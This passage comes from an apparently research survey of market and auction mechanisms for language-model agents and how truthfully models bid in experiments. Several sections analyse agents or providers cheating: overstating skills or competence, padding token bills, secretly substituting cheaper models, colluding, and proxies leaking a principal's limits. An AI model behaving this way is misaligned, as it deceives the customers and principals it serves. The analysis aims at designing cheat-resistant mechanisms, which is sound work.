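Another way to impose a limit is to let the proxy choose the best bid from an allowed set. When Dube gave five models a menu of four bids, four of the models picked the best one, so their clients had no reason to lie, but GPT-4o bid too high. Explaining the soft cap's formula to the models worked less well. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted their bids almost perfectly, but the other three miscalculated and left their clients with more to gain from lying than before.

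Because Dube chose the cap, the test can't show how large the incentive is under limits that firms actually use. The regret of 5.79 follows arithmetically once a model bids half the stated value. The test does provide evidence that many current models bid this way, at least against a single rival whose bids follow a simple known pattern. It measures what clients could gain but not what they would do, because no client in the test chose a description. A real client would have to discover the cap before it could work out how much to exaggerate.

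### Proxies that misunderstand an honest principal

Proxies could be most useful when a full report would be a burden, such as when a bidder has to value every combination of items. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, built proxies that question a bidder in ordinary language and estimate the values the bidder hasn't stated. In simulated auctions of six items among three bidders, the best design needed two exchanges with each bidder to reach 75 per cent of the greatest possible total value, while a conventional method needed ten.

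Huang and colleagues assume that bidders are honest with their proxies and leave strategic lies to future work. Dube's identity implies that this assumption is safe only if the proxy already makes the best report it can. That is doubtful here, because the auction charges winners the full value that their proxies report. If a proxy learned its bidder's values perfectly, the bidder would make no profit and so would have a reason to understate them. The proxies reduce their own estimates by a quarter, partly to keep bidders from overpaying, but they don't reduce the values that bidders state directly.

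An honest principal can also lose because its proxy misunderstands it. In the earlier second-price example, suppose the principal says 200 and the proxy understands 140. The principal misses profitable purchases when the rival bids between 140 and 200, which lowers its average profit from 66.7 to 60.7. If the proxy understands 260 instead, the principal loses the same amount on average, because the proxy sometimes pays more than the item is worth. If the proxy always hears 60 too little, the principal can correct the error by saying 260. So within-range regret can come from a proxy's incompetence as well as from disloyalty. If the errors are random, no change to the description will reliably correct them.

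Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, measured such errors in a simulation of university course allocation. Each student wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and a language model then answered questions about which of two timetables the student would prefer. The models were right at least 71 per cent of the time. They often made errors when asked only for an answer if the text was long and mentioned many courses. They did better when prompted to recall the courses in each timetable and work through the student's preferences step by step.

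The system also estimated each student's preferences with a training method that allows for wrong answers. In theory, the method can recover the true preferences if more than half of the answers are right. The proxies raised the value of students' timetables by 19.3 per cent over timetables based on the students' own form entries, and students preferred the new timetable in 74 per cent of cases. A proxy can therefore make frequent mistakes and still help, because people make mistakes on forms too. But another language model wrote the students' paragraphs, and students didn't compete with each other in the test because every course had unlimited places.

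### Certifying a proxy, and doing it again

A principal can't easily calculate a proxy's within-range regret, because a language model accepts too many possible descriptions to check them all. Dube proposes estimating it from samples and issuing a certificate that lists the exact version of the proxy, an upper limit on the gain from lying, and the level of confidence in that limit. The estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many.

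The certificate has to name a version because an update can change how the proxy responds to the same description. In Dube's test, the best inflation for clients was 1.44 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.76 times with Claude Sonnet 5. Updates can also change shopping agents' behaviour substantially. During the research for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The new version often favoured a different product from the same selection, and a slight bias against the top row of the page became a strong bias towards it.

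Providers may also update a model without renaming it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect found with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 was absent from all eight repeat runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, but this is only one case.

A platform doesn't need to run a full new test after every update. Suppose there are n proxies, an update moves no proxy's report by more than Δ, and a principal's payoff changes by at most L for each unit that any report moves. Dube proves that the gain from lying then rises by at most 2LnΔ. The platform can add up these bounds and test again only when the total exceeds a margin it has chosen. But a tiny change in a bid can decide who wins an auction, so payoffs may jump by more than the limit L assumes. The limit is more plausible when rival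 bids are uncertain enough to smooth out these jumps on average. The platform also has to know that an update has happened and measure how far the reports have moved.

A certificate of low regret doesn't prove that a proxy is loyal, since the proxy that always bids 10 would pass. Dube thinks the most important open problem is how to certify what a proxy is really trying to achieve. Some researchers instead test whether agents fulfil specific duties. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) checks whether a negotiating agent accepts terms worse than its principal's limit, exceeds its authority or reveals confidential facts.

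Dube's model assumes that only the proxy uses the description, but a proxy that bargains may reveal its principal's limit, as Varian warned. *Loyal Agents* (2026) therefore defines loyalty as control over the principal's information, and trains models against a simulated opponent that tries to infer that information. Such leaks are already a practical concern, since *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists commercial services that telephone businesses to negotiate bills or ask about prices for a user. A proxy for these jobs needs tests of what it reveals in conversation as well as what it bids.

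## Task markets proposed for language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several markets in which language-model agents compete for tasks. Many of the papers use terms from mechanism design, and some claim that their rules reward honesty, but few prove it. One of the strongest proofs is for a rule under which providers are expected to cheat to a limited extent.

### Auctions with no payments

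Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, use an auction to choose a model for each step of a problem. Each candidate model states how confident it is that it can do the step. The system then corrects this figure, using data on how often stated confidence proved right on earlier benchmarks. If p is the corrected confidence and C is a cost between 0 and 1, based on the model's price and speed, the model's bid is

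pᵞ − βC.

The model with the highest bid wins. The exponent γ, which is at most 1, makes differences between high confidences matter less, and β sets how much cost matters. Suppose γ is 1, one model has a confidence of 0.9 and a cost of 0.6, and another has a confidence of 0.8 and a cost of 0.1. The first model wins if β is 0.001, but the second wins if β is 0.5.

In Agora, the winning model receives no payment, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. This is enough for an operator that controls all the models and only has to correct their honest mistakes. If the models had separate owners who earned a fee for each step, an owner could have its model state modest confidence while Agora was learning its corrections, then raise its claims later. Agora can keep updating the corrections only if it has data on which answers were right.

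Two related systems are also designed for a single operator. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, agents bid with written plans, which the system scores for cost and value. The method reduced use of the largest agent by 53 per cent and total cost by 35 per cent. *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) uses a VCG auction with a budget to decide which agents may speak in a group discussion. A neural network calculates the bids, and training rewards the agents for completing the task cheaply. The bids therefore don't represent the private interests of separate owners, which VCG was designed to handle.

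### Contractors that describe themselves

*COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) covers agents with separate owners. A client agent splits its work into subtasks and compares the cost of doing each one itself with the prices contractors quote. It ranks the suitable contractors by cost, reliability, speed and security. One time in ten, it picks a contractor at random to learn more about the market. The contractor receives its quoted price after the client checks the work.

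A contractor therefore has the same reason to inflate its price as a bidder in any auction where winners receive their own bids. It can also gain by overstating its skills. With the paper's typical weights, 80 per cent of a contractor's skill score comes from how well its profile matches the task, and 20 per cent from past performance. A contractor with no record can thus score up to 0.8, which is above the 0.7 the client requires. The design includes certificates based on benchmark tests, but Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes honest reports. They prove one theorem, which is that the client's choices settle into a stable pattern when market conditions don't change.

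The reported cost savings are also doubtful. In a test with real models, doing a task locally cost $0.00002, while contractors charged between $0.80 and $2.00. Outsourcing should have made every task at least 40,000 times as expensive. The paper instead reports an overall saving of 20.3 per cent and savings of up to 344 per cent on single tasks, even though a saving above 100 per cent would mean that the contractor had paid the client.

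### A reputation score on a blockchain

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, claim that their rules give agents no rational reason to overstate their abilities. Agents register on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, and declare their skills. For each task, a program on the blockchain gives every agent a score:

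λ₁ × skill match + λ₂ × reputation − λ₃ × current workload.

The agent with the highest score gets the task, which carries a fixed reward. The program then moves the agent's reputation and skill ratings part of the way towards its results on that task.

The claim about honesty relies on a formula for an agent's expected profit, which subtracts a penalty for each required skill the agent lacks. But the program initially uses the agent's own declaration to determine which skills are missing, so an agent that falsely declares a skill removes the penalty and improves its chance of winning.

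Suppose all the weights are 1, and agents A and B have no other work and reputations of 0.5. A task needs two skills. A's true ratings are 0.8 and 0.2, while B's are both 0.8, so B should win. If A claims a rating of 1 for its weaker skill, its average rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and it wins instead. Say A then fails completely, and each rating moves a tenth of the way to zero. A's reputation falls to 0.45 and its skill average to 0.81. Its score of 1.26 is now below B's 1.30, so B gets the next task of this kind. But an honest A would have lost both tasks, so A gains from lying if it had a fair chance of earning the first reward and its lower ratings lose it little other work.

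Qi and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 GPT-4 agents and 100 tasks over 50 rounds. The success rate rose from 80 to 94 per cent, but they report no test with lying agents. Such a test would have shown little, because the simulator calculated an agent's chance of success from the same skill profile that the program used to assign tasks. An agent that falsely claimed a skill would therefore have been more likely to succeed.

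### What repeated dealing can secure

A reputation can still discipline an agent if the agent has enough future work to lose. Suppose a buyer pays 10 per task, and an agent has promised to use a strong model that costs it 6. It could secretly use a weak model that costs 1, which would gain it 5 immediately. The buyer catches a cheat with probability q and never hires it again. After each task, the buyer has another with probability s. An honest agent can then expect future profits of 4s/(1 − s), so honesty is best if

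5 ≤ q × 4s/(1 − s).

The chance of another task must be at least 56 per cent if the buyer always catches cheating, and at least 93 per cent if it catches only one cheat in ten.

Under these conditions, honesty is an equilibrium. It isn't a dominant strategy, and it can break down in several ways:

- **The other agents lie.** If a rival takes all the future work by making bigger claims, an honest agent has no future profit to protect. If every rival has already cheated, the buyer may have to rehire an agent it caught.
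- **The agent knows which task is the last.** It then loses nothing by cheating on that task. If the buyer expects this, good behaviour on the previous task earns no reward either, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first task.
- **The agent can change its name.** Newcomers to the blockchain system start with a reputation of 0.5, but the 20 agents finished with an average of 0.488. The average agent would have improved its standing by registering again. (This average is itself puzzling, because the update rule should have pulled reputations towards the average task score, which was 0.82.)
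- **The score measures success and not honesty.** An agent that honestly reports a 60 per cent chance of success and then fails loses as much reputation as one that claimed 95 per cent.

The buyer can partly solve the last problem by scoring agents on the squared difference between the probability they state and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. On average, the squared difference is smallest when an agent states the probability it believes. But an agent could still gain by exaggerating if the extra tasks it wins are worth more to it than a better score.

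### Passing a task to a better neighbour

*AgentSociety* (Kesari and Kesari, 2026) rewards agents for passing work to others that can do it better. Agents are connected in a network, and each can communicate only with its neighbours. When a request arrives, each agent reports its competence to a central ledger and either keeps its one vote or passes it to a neighbour. Votes accumulate along each chain, and the agent at the end of the chain with the most votes does the task.

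The ledger pays the agents that could have won the task by keeping their votes. Each is paid in proportion to how far its reported competence exceeds that of the agent before it. Suppose A passes its vote to B, B passes both votes to C, and they report competences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the ledger pays 100 per unit of competence, A receives 50, B receives 20, and C receives 20 plus the cost of the work. The total depends only on the competence of C, which does the task.

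An agent may report more than its own competence if a neighbour has told it that the neighbour can do better. If B tells A that B's competence is 0.7, A can report 0.7 and collect 70, which leaves B with nothing. B does better to tell A 0.51, which is just enough to win A's vote and leaves B with 19.

Kesari and Kesari prove that an agent does at least as well by passing its vote to a neighbour that has claimed higher competence as by keeping it. Their proof assumes that forbidden misreports carry an infinite penalty, as the 1989 paper on couriers did, and that the ledger can detect them. For the competence reports, they establish only a Nash equilibrium in which agents overstate their own competence to the ledger and understate it to their neighbours, so the payments lead agents to cooperate but not to report truthfully.

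Language models didn't always pass their votes in the way that is best in theory. GPT-5-mini did so 81 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 46 per cent. In separate tests on standard benchmarks, the network outperformed the best single model. The researchers measured each agent's competence on a sample of the questions beforehand, so these tests didn't depend on agents' knowledge of their own abilities.

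### Cheaper models and padded bills

Agents also buy answers from companies that run language models, and these providers can cheat after they have won the work. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways. A provider can run a cheaper model than the customer requested, such as Qwen3-30B instead of the much larger Qwen3-235B. It can also bill for more tokens than it used. The customer may be unable to check the count, because some models produce hidden reasoning and the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way.

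Billing for hidden reasoning that never took place is like inventing a phantom letter, except that the customer can't ask to see the reasoning. Filler text that the model actually generates is closer to a decoy. Substitution differs from both because the task is real, but the provider lies about how it did the task.

A flat price per answer would remove the gain from padding, but it would give the provider a reason to shorten its answers. The provider would still profit from substituting another model for the advertised one. Statistical tests can compare a service's output with the advertised model's, and secure hardware can certify which model ran. Cao and colleagues instead make providers compete for a long series of queries.

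### Paying for the second-best service

In their model, a user has T queries and can measure the value of each answer. The user's net benefit is this value minus the bill. Suppose honest service from three providers would give the user average net benefits of 10, 6 and 3 per query. The mechanism has four phases:

1. **Exploration.** The user sends each provider a batch of n queries and measures its average net benefit.
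2. **Exploitation.** The user tells the best provider the runner-up's average, which is 6, and sends it most of the remaining queries. If the provider's average falls noticeably below 6, the user stops.
3. **First blind trust phase.** The best provider gets n more queries if it met the target, and each of the others gets n regardless. The user checks nothing.
4. **Second blind trust phase.** Each provider gets another unchecked batch, which is larger if the provider did well in exploration.

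During the long second phase, the best provider can use a cheaper model or pad its bills until the user's net benefit drops from 10 to 6. The provider keeps the gain, much as the winner of a second-lowest-bid auction keeps the gap between its own cost and the next bid. The third phase is needed because the provider would otherwise have nothing to lose near the end of the second.

The fourth phase makes honesty pay in the first. If a provider charges p per token and an answer can have at most L tokens, an unchecked query is worth up to pL to the provider, which can spend nothing and bill for the maximum. A provider that gave the user an average net benefit of u in exploration receives

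n × (3 + 2u/(pL))

unchecked queries in the fourth phase. The part that depends on u is worth 2nu, or twice the user's total net benefit from that provider in exploration. Padding a bill by $1 during exploration therefore gains the provider $1 and later costs it $2. Substituting a cheaper model doesn't pay either, provided that every dollar it saves costs the user at least a dollar in value.

Cao and colleagues prove that this plan is approximately dominant for each provider. With high probability, no other strategy would earn a provider more than an extra O(T¹⁻ᵋ log T) over all T queries, whatever the other providers do. The designer chooses ε between 0 and 1/2, and O(·) leaves out a constant factor. The limit on the total gain grows with T, but the limit per query shrinks towards zero. If ε is 0.3, the limit per query is 0.22 times that constant for a million queries and 0.04 times it for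 a billion, so providers may have more to gain per query by deviating when the series is short.

Over T queries, the user's total net benefit is at least what honest service from the runner-up would provide, minus O(T¹⁻ᵋ log T + T²ᵋ). The T²ᵋ term comes from the exploration and blind trust phases. A larger ε reduces the first term but raises the second, and the two grow at about the same rate when ε is 1/3. With three providers, a million queries and ε at 0.3, exploration uses about 12,000 queries and the blind trust phases use at least 48,000, if every provider's service is worth its price.

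The user can't do much better. For large T, no mechanism with this kind of approximate dominance can guarantee the user any fixed fraction of the gap between the best provider and the runner-up. In the example, it couldn't guarantee even 6.04 per query instead of 6. A provider worth 10 can always behave like one worth slightly more than 6. To make it reveal its quality, the user would have to offer it as much profit as it could make by pretending, and the user can only offer more queries. In the proof, the best provider improves from case to case while the runner-up stays the same, until the user would have to promise more than T queries.

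In simulations, the recommended plan earned the best provider more on average than any of five alternatives, but the simulated providers followed fixed strategies and didn't search for better ones. The maximum-flow problems in the test were easy to mark automatically, but a user who can't judge each answer can't run the mechanism. Cao and colleagues assume that providers don't collude and that the user is honest. If the two best providers cooperated, or were one company under two names, the runner-up could perform badly on purpose and lower the target to 3. A dishonest user could claim that the runner-up had scored 9, just as a dishonest buyer can invent a rival bid.

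### What the communication standards specify

Two standards are widely used to connect agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025, lets agents advertise their skills, send one another tasks and report progress. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, but that neither standard guarantees that an exchange between agents will be efficient, individually rational or strategy-proof. Bhatt and colleagues add that the basic A2A protocol doesn't cover payment. An A2A user could run a VCG auction or hire the agent with the most impressive description.

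Albayaydh and Zhao propose an extension to A2A that would specify a sealed-bid auction with VCG payments. Bidders first send a coded version of their bids so that they can't change them later. Software between the agents blocks messages that break the rules, but it can't tell whether a bid is truthful.

In one test of the auction, three agents bid for an item that they valued at 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B bid its true value in only one of 30 trials, with winning bids from 75 to 100. These misreports had no effect on the outcome, since any bid above 65 won at a price of 65. In a separate test, three agents had to agree on how to divide five tasks without an auction, and they succeeded in only one of 24 trials.

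*Agent Exchange* proposes a whole marketplace, an auction platform modelled on online advertising. Separate components turn users' goals into tasks, track agents' performance and organise teams. The paper describes its contribution as practical engineering. None of these papers names an operating marketplace that allocates tasks by a strategy-proof rule, although an operator could use such a rule without publishing it.

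### The proposals compared

The proposals below handle more complicated markets but come with weaker guarantees of honest reporting than are possible in simpler settings, such as the single-task model of Bollini and colleagues.

| Proposal | What agents report | Who gets the work | Payment | Proof about honesty | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Confidence | The model with the highest corrected confidence, less a deduction for cost | None | None | Five main benchmarks; 71.9% on MMLU-Pro exam questions, against 68.1% for the stronger model alone |
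| Bhatt and colleagues | Skills and price | The best-ranked contractor, or sometimes a random one | The quoted price | None; the model assumes honest reports | 239 simulations and 240 tasks with real models; reported savings of 41.8% and 20.3% |
| Qi and colleagues | Skills | The agent with the best combination of skills, reputation and workload | A fixed reward | None | 20 agents, 100 tasks, 50 rounds; success rose from 80% to 94%, with no test of lying |
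| Kesari and Kesari | Competence | The agent at the end of the chain with the most votes | Shares of a total set by that agent's competence | Passing a vote to a better neighbour is never worse than keeping it; reports are only an equilibrium; detectable lies carry an infinite penalty | 65.5% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, against 57.1% for the best single model |
| Cao and colleagues | Number of tokens | Mostly the best provider in a trial period | A price per token, plus unchecked queries | An approximately dominant strategy that includes some cheating; no collusion, and an honest user | Three simulated providers, one million queries, all 216 combinations of six strategies |
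| Albayaydh and Zhao | Value of an item | The highest bidder gets the item | The winner pays the second-highest bid | The standard result for this auction | 30 auctions per model; truthful winning bids in 30 for one model and 1 for the other |

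## How truthfully language-model agents report in experiments

A designer can prove that honesty is an agent's best strategy, but it takes experiments to find out whether a given model will be honest. In Albayaydh and Zhao's small test, one model's winning bids were always truthful and another's almost never were. Larger experiments have tested models in auctions and two-sided matching markets.

In most of these auctions, agents bid to buy an item instead of to sell their work, so bidding less than the item is worth to them is like overstating their costs in a task auction.

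### Sealed bids and rising prices

Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with five models for *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last revised September 2026). Three copies of one model competed in each auction. Each copy received its own value for the item and instructions to maximise its expected profit. The auctions were independent, so bidders couldn't learn from earlier results.

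The researchers compared sealed bids with a *clock auction*, which resembles the falling-price auction for one task but is used for selling, so the price rises instead. It starts at zero and goes up in steps of 50 cents, and the winner pays the price at which its last rival dropped out.

The table shows each group's average error, the distance between its bids and the true values as a percentage of the average value. The clock auctions used related values, so an item worth a lot to one bidder tended to be worth a lot to the others. The fair comparison for them is with the second column of figures.

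| Bidders | Sealed bids, unrelated values | Sealed bids, related values | Clock, rivals' exits visible | Clock, rivals' exits hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.6% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 9.6% | 5.7% | Too few bids |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 8.0% | Too few bids | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 1.4% | No bids | No bids |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 53.1% | Too few bids | Too few bids |

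The clock auction reduced errors for every model that produced at least 30 usable bids. GPT-5 mini, the only reasoning model of the five, made almost perfectly truthful sealed bids but never finished a clock auction, because it stated the best strategy instead of answering at each price. A format that helps weaker models may therefore need adapting for stronger ones.

The human figures are approximate, because Shah and colleagues had to reconstruct them from summary statistics in older papers, but the direction of the errors is clearer. In a 1993 experiment with sealed bids, 67 per cent of human bids were above the bidder's value, 27 per cent were equal to it and 6 per cent were below. Models mostly bid too low. Of the bids that missed the true value by more than 2 per cent, 81 per cent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, while about two thirds of Claude's were too high.

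A strategy-proof payment rule helped most of these models. When winners paid their own bids, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini missed the theoretically best bid by 24 to 28 per cent on average, compared with about 25 per cent for people.

### Why a rising price helps

People also bid more honestly in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions. In Li's 2017 experiment, according to Shah and colleagues, about half of the participants bid honestly when bids were sealed, and about 40 per cent bid too much. Li's explanation is that the clock auction is obviously strategy-proof, so bidders don't have to work out what their rivals might do.

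Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, proposes a further explanation, that the clock encourages bidders to compare bids that are close together. Suppose an item is worth $3.50 to you, bids must be in whole dollars, and nobody wins if the top bids tie. Your best bid is $4. To see that it beats $7, you have to consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, because a $7 bid would win at a loss against each of them. To see that it beats $5, you need to consider only a rival bid of $4, and for $3, only a rival bid of $3. You can therefore start from any bid and reach $4 through a series of easy comparisons. A bidder in a clock auction makes such a comparison at every price, when it decides whether to leave now or stay for one more step.

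Zhang also argues that Li's definition doesn't capture everything that makes a choice easy. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other's. Raising your number by one always gets you one more, so 10 is clearly the best choice. But it isn't obviously dominant in Li's sense, because the least you could get by picking 10 is 10, which is less than the 200 you could get by picking 0.

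The main evidence for Zhang's explanation comes from a 2022 experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch. Participants in one group submitted a sealed bid, then watched a price rise until it reached their bid and they were out of the auction. They made no decisions while the price rose, so this format wasn't obviously strategy-proof. Even so, it removed about half the difference in errors between sealed bids and a full clock auction. Letting people decide as the price rose removed another 12 per cent, which could be due to chance, and showing them when rivals left removed almost 40 per cent.

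Zhang credits the first half to the comparison of nearby bids, but acknowledges that people may instead have learned from watching the results. The paper reinterprets the 2022 data and proposes a new experiment that had not taken place by October 2026.

Models can bid more truthfully with a clock even without feedback or a view of their rivals. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran one-off auctions among three bidders with values from $0 to $49, and hid rivals' exits. With sealed bids, all four models bid too little on average. The clock cut the average shortfall from $5.30 to $0.30 for Gemma 3 27B, from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o, from $1.60 to $1.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from $0.50 to $0.10 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This result fits both Li's explanation and Zhang's, because the clock makes honesty obviously safe and also presents nearby bids for comparison.

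### Matching agents with clients

In a matching market, agents on one side apply to the other side, which also has preferences. Suppose three agents want to work for three clients. Client Z will take anyone, and the other rankings are as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Client Y | Client X | Client Z |
| Agent B | Client X | Client Y | Client Z |
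| Agent C | Client X | Client Y | Client Z |
| Client X | Agent A | Agent C | Agent B |
| Client Y | Agent B | Agent A | Agent C |

Under *deferred acceptance*, each agent applies to its first choice. Each client provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choices. A client can replace the agent it is holding if one it prefers applies later. Here, A applies to Y, while B and C apply to X, which keeps C. B then applies to Y and displaces A. A applies to X and displaces C. C applies to Y, is rejected, and ends up with Z. The final pairs are A with X, B with Y and C with Z.

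This result is *stable*, meaning that no agent and client would both prefer each other to the partners they got. The procedure is also strategy-proof for the agents. Because acceptances are provisional, an agent doesn't reduce its chances with other clients by trying its favourite first.

However, A and B would both prefer to swap clients. C gained nothing by applying to X, but the application pushed B out. *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* (EADA) detects such applications, removes the client from the applicant's list and runs the procedure again. A then gets Y, B gets X and C still gets Z. The agents can't improve on this result by trading, but it isn't stable, since C and X would rather have each other. EADA isn't strategy-proof either, because in some markets an agent can gain by misreporting.

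The Boston mechanism makes every acceptance final. If B is honest, it loses X to C and ends up with Z because Y has already accepted A, but it can get Y by claiming that Y is its first choice.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* compared these rules in markets with five agents on each side. The models were GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each rule and model, the researchers ran 100 trials of every combination of five sets of preferences and three stories about who was applying to whom. Every agent saw everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. Each was told to get a partner as high as possible on its true list.

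The truth-telling rate is the share of applicants whose submitted ranking exactly matched their true one. The human figures come from earlier experiments.

| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants | Models' truth-telling rate | Human truth-telling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | 45–55% |
| EADA | No | 87% | 65–70% |
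| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston mechanism | No | Far lower than the others | Not compared |

The models' figures for deferred acceptance and EADA are averages over the two sets of preferences where an agent could gain by lying under EADA. The comparison with people is fairly direct for these two rules, because the instructions came from the human experiment, but looser for the other rules. People were more honest under EADA than under deferred acceptance, even though only deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, while the models were more honest under deferred acceptance.

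This comparison is open to some doubt because the paper's printed prompt for deferred acceptance includes the step that strikes clients from lists, which belongs only to EADA. This is probably a misprint, since truth-telling rates differed between the two rules in almost every setting, which would be unlikely if the prompts were identical. But if the models did receive this prompt, the 95 per cent figure does not measure truth-telling under deferred acceptance.

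Agents weren't always more truthful under strategy-proof mechanisms. Gemini was generally less truthful under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under EADA, which isn't. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. An agent can't gain by lying under top trading cycles, so these misreports were mistakes, and they harmed other agents too. Honest reports would always have led to an efficient result, but in some job-market settings fewer than half of the results were efficient.

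Models, GPT-5.2 in particular, were also less truthful when the applicants were job seekers than when they were parents seeking nursery places or students, although the preferences and rules were the same. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that reports honestly in one kind of market will do so in another.

Zhu and colleagues tested their four older models on deferred acceptance with four students and four schools, aiming for 50 repetitions. The share of school pairs that a student ranked in the wrong order was 1 per cent for GPT-4o, 3 per cent for Gemma, 6 per cent for Claude and 8 per cent for Gemini. This measure is more lenient than the truth-telling rate, because a student that swaps two neighbouring schools gets only one of six pairs wrong, even though its report as a whole is false.

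They also tried an obviously strategy-proof version, in which the students took turns answering simple questions, such as whether a certain school was their favourite of those left. Claude made errors in 8.2 per cent of these decisions and Gemma in 1.4 per cent, while GPT-4o and Gemini made none. An error in a single decision isn't comparable with an error in a full ranking, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the simpler format helped.

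### Changing the words but not the rules

Shah and colleagues also tested whether models bid more honestly when a sealed-bid auction is described as a clock auction, in which the price rises until bidders leave. They kept the payment rule the same but told the models to treat their bid as the price at which they would leave an imaginary clock auction.

| Model | Average error, standard wording | Average error, clock wording | Bids within 2% of true value |
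|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | Rose from 28% to 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | Fell from 28% to 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | Fell from 62% to 37% |

Clock wording also almost halved the errors of Gemma 3 27B, from 26.3 to 13.5 per cent. Claude stopped overbidding but began to underbid slightly. Gemini got worse. Shah and colleagues say that it had little room to improve, which could explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. An actual clock was more dependable, reducing errors wherever there was enough data.

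Zhu and colleagues added different pieces of text to the standard rules. The table gives averages across their four older models.

| Addition to the prompt | Average error in auctions | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| A list of what can happen after a bid or ranking | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| A statement of why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| A request to predict what others will do | $3.93 | 5.1% |
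| A request to consider what others expect of you | $3.87 | 9.1% |
| A request to plan for a first rejection | Not tested | 7.8% |
| An instruction to be averse to risk | $4.71 | 18.8% |

The safety statement for auctions was that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay. For matching, it was that a rejection only sends an application on to the next choice. Both the statements and the lists of outcomes helped, although the improvements in the auctions narrowly miss the usual significance threshold when corrected for all 20 prompts that the researchers tried.

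Asking models to think harder about their rivals generally increased their errors, probably because it led them to look for a strategy when none was needed. The effect varied between models. Gemma's ranking errors rose from 2.6 to 14.3 per cent when it had to consider what others expected of it, while Gemini's fell slightly.

The models also wrote a short plan before each bid, but these plans were a poor guide to whether a change in the prompt had worked. The safety statement improved bids, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its main point. A request to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2 to 43 per cent but barely changed bids. To find out whether an explanation works, an operator should therefore check the reports that agents send rather than the reasons they give. Such checks are cheap. The GPT-4o experiments by Shah and colleagues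 cost less than $400, compared with about $15,000 for a similar study with people.

### Habit, recognition or reasoning?

A model might report truthfully because it has a habit of honesty, because it recognises a textbook mechanism and recalls the standard answer, or because it works out that it gains nothing by lying. The reason matters to a designer, because a habit of honesty would keep reports truthful even under a badly designed protocol, but recognition wouldn't help under unfamiliar rules.

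The models' truthfulness changed with the rules, so a simple habit of honesty doesn't explain the evidence. In the matching experiment, the same models that were almost always truthful under deferred acceptance often lied under the Boston mechanism, where lying was to their advantage. In auctions, GPT-5 mini bid its true value when the winner paid the second-highest bid. When the winner paid its own bid, the model bid about two thirds of its value, the equilibrium bid for three bidders, with an average error of only 0.08 per cent.

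Some older models habitually underbid. The most common plan in Zhu and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions was to bid just below the true value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66 per cent of auctions with that rule, 68 per cent where the winner paid the second-highest bid, and 60 per cent where the winner paid the third-highest. Its bids averaged between 82 and 88 per cent of its value under all three rules.

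Some models also showed signs of recognizing the mechanism they faced. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, they named it and mentioned dominant strategies, although the prompts did neither. But a model that names a mechanism may still be reasoning about it, so this doesn't show that the models relied on recognition alone.

Zhu and colleagues ran the most informative test in an extra set of auctions with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description of the rule, the models' bids missed their true values by an average of only 3 cents. The researchers then reworded the same rule, telling each bidder that the highest rival bid would be its "price to win" and that it would pay this price if it bid more. A model that worked out its best bid from the rule should have bid the same under both descriptions.

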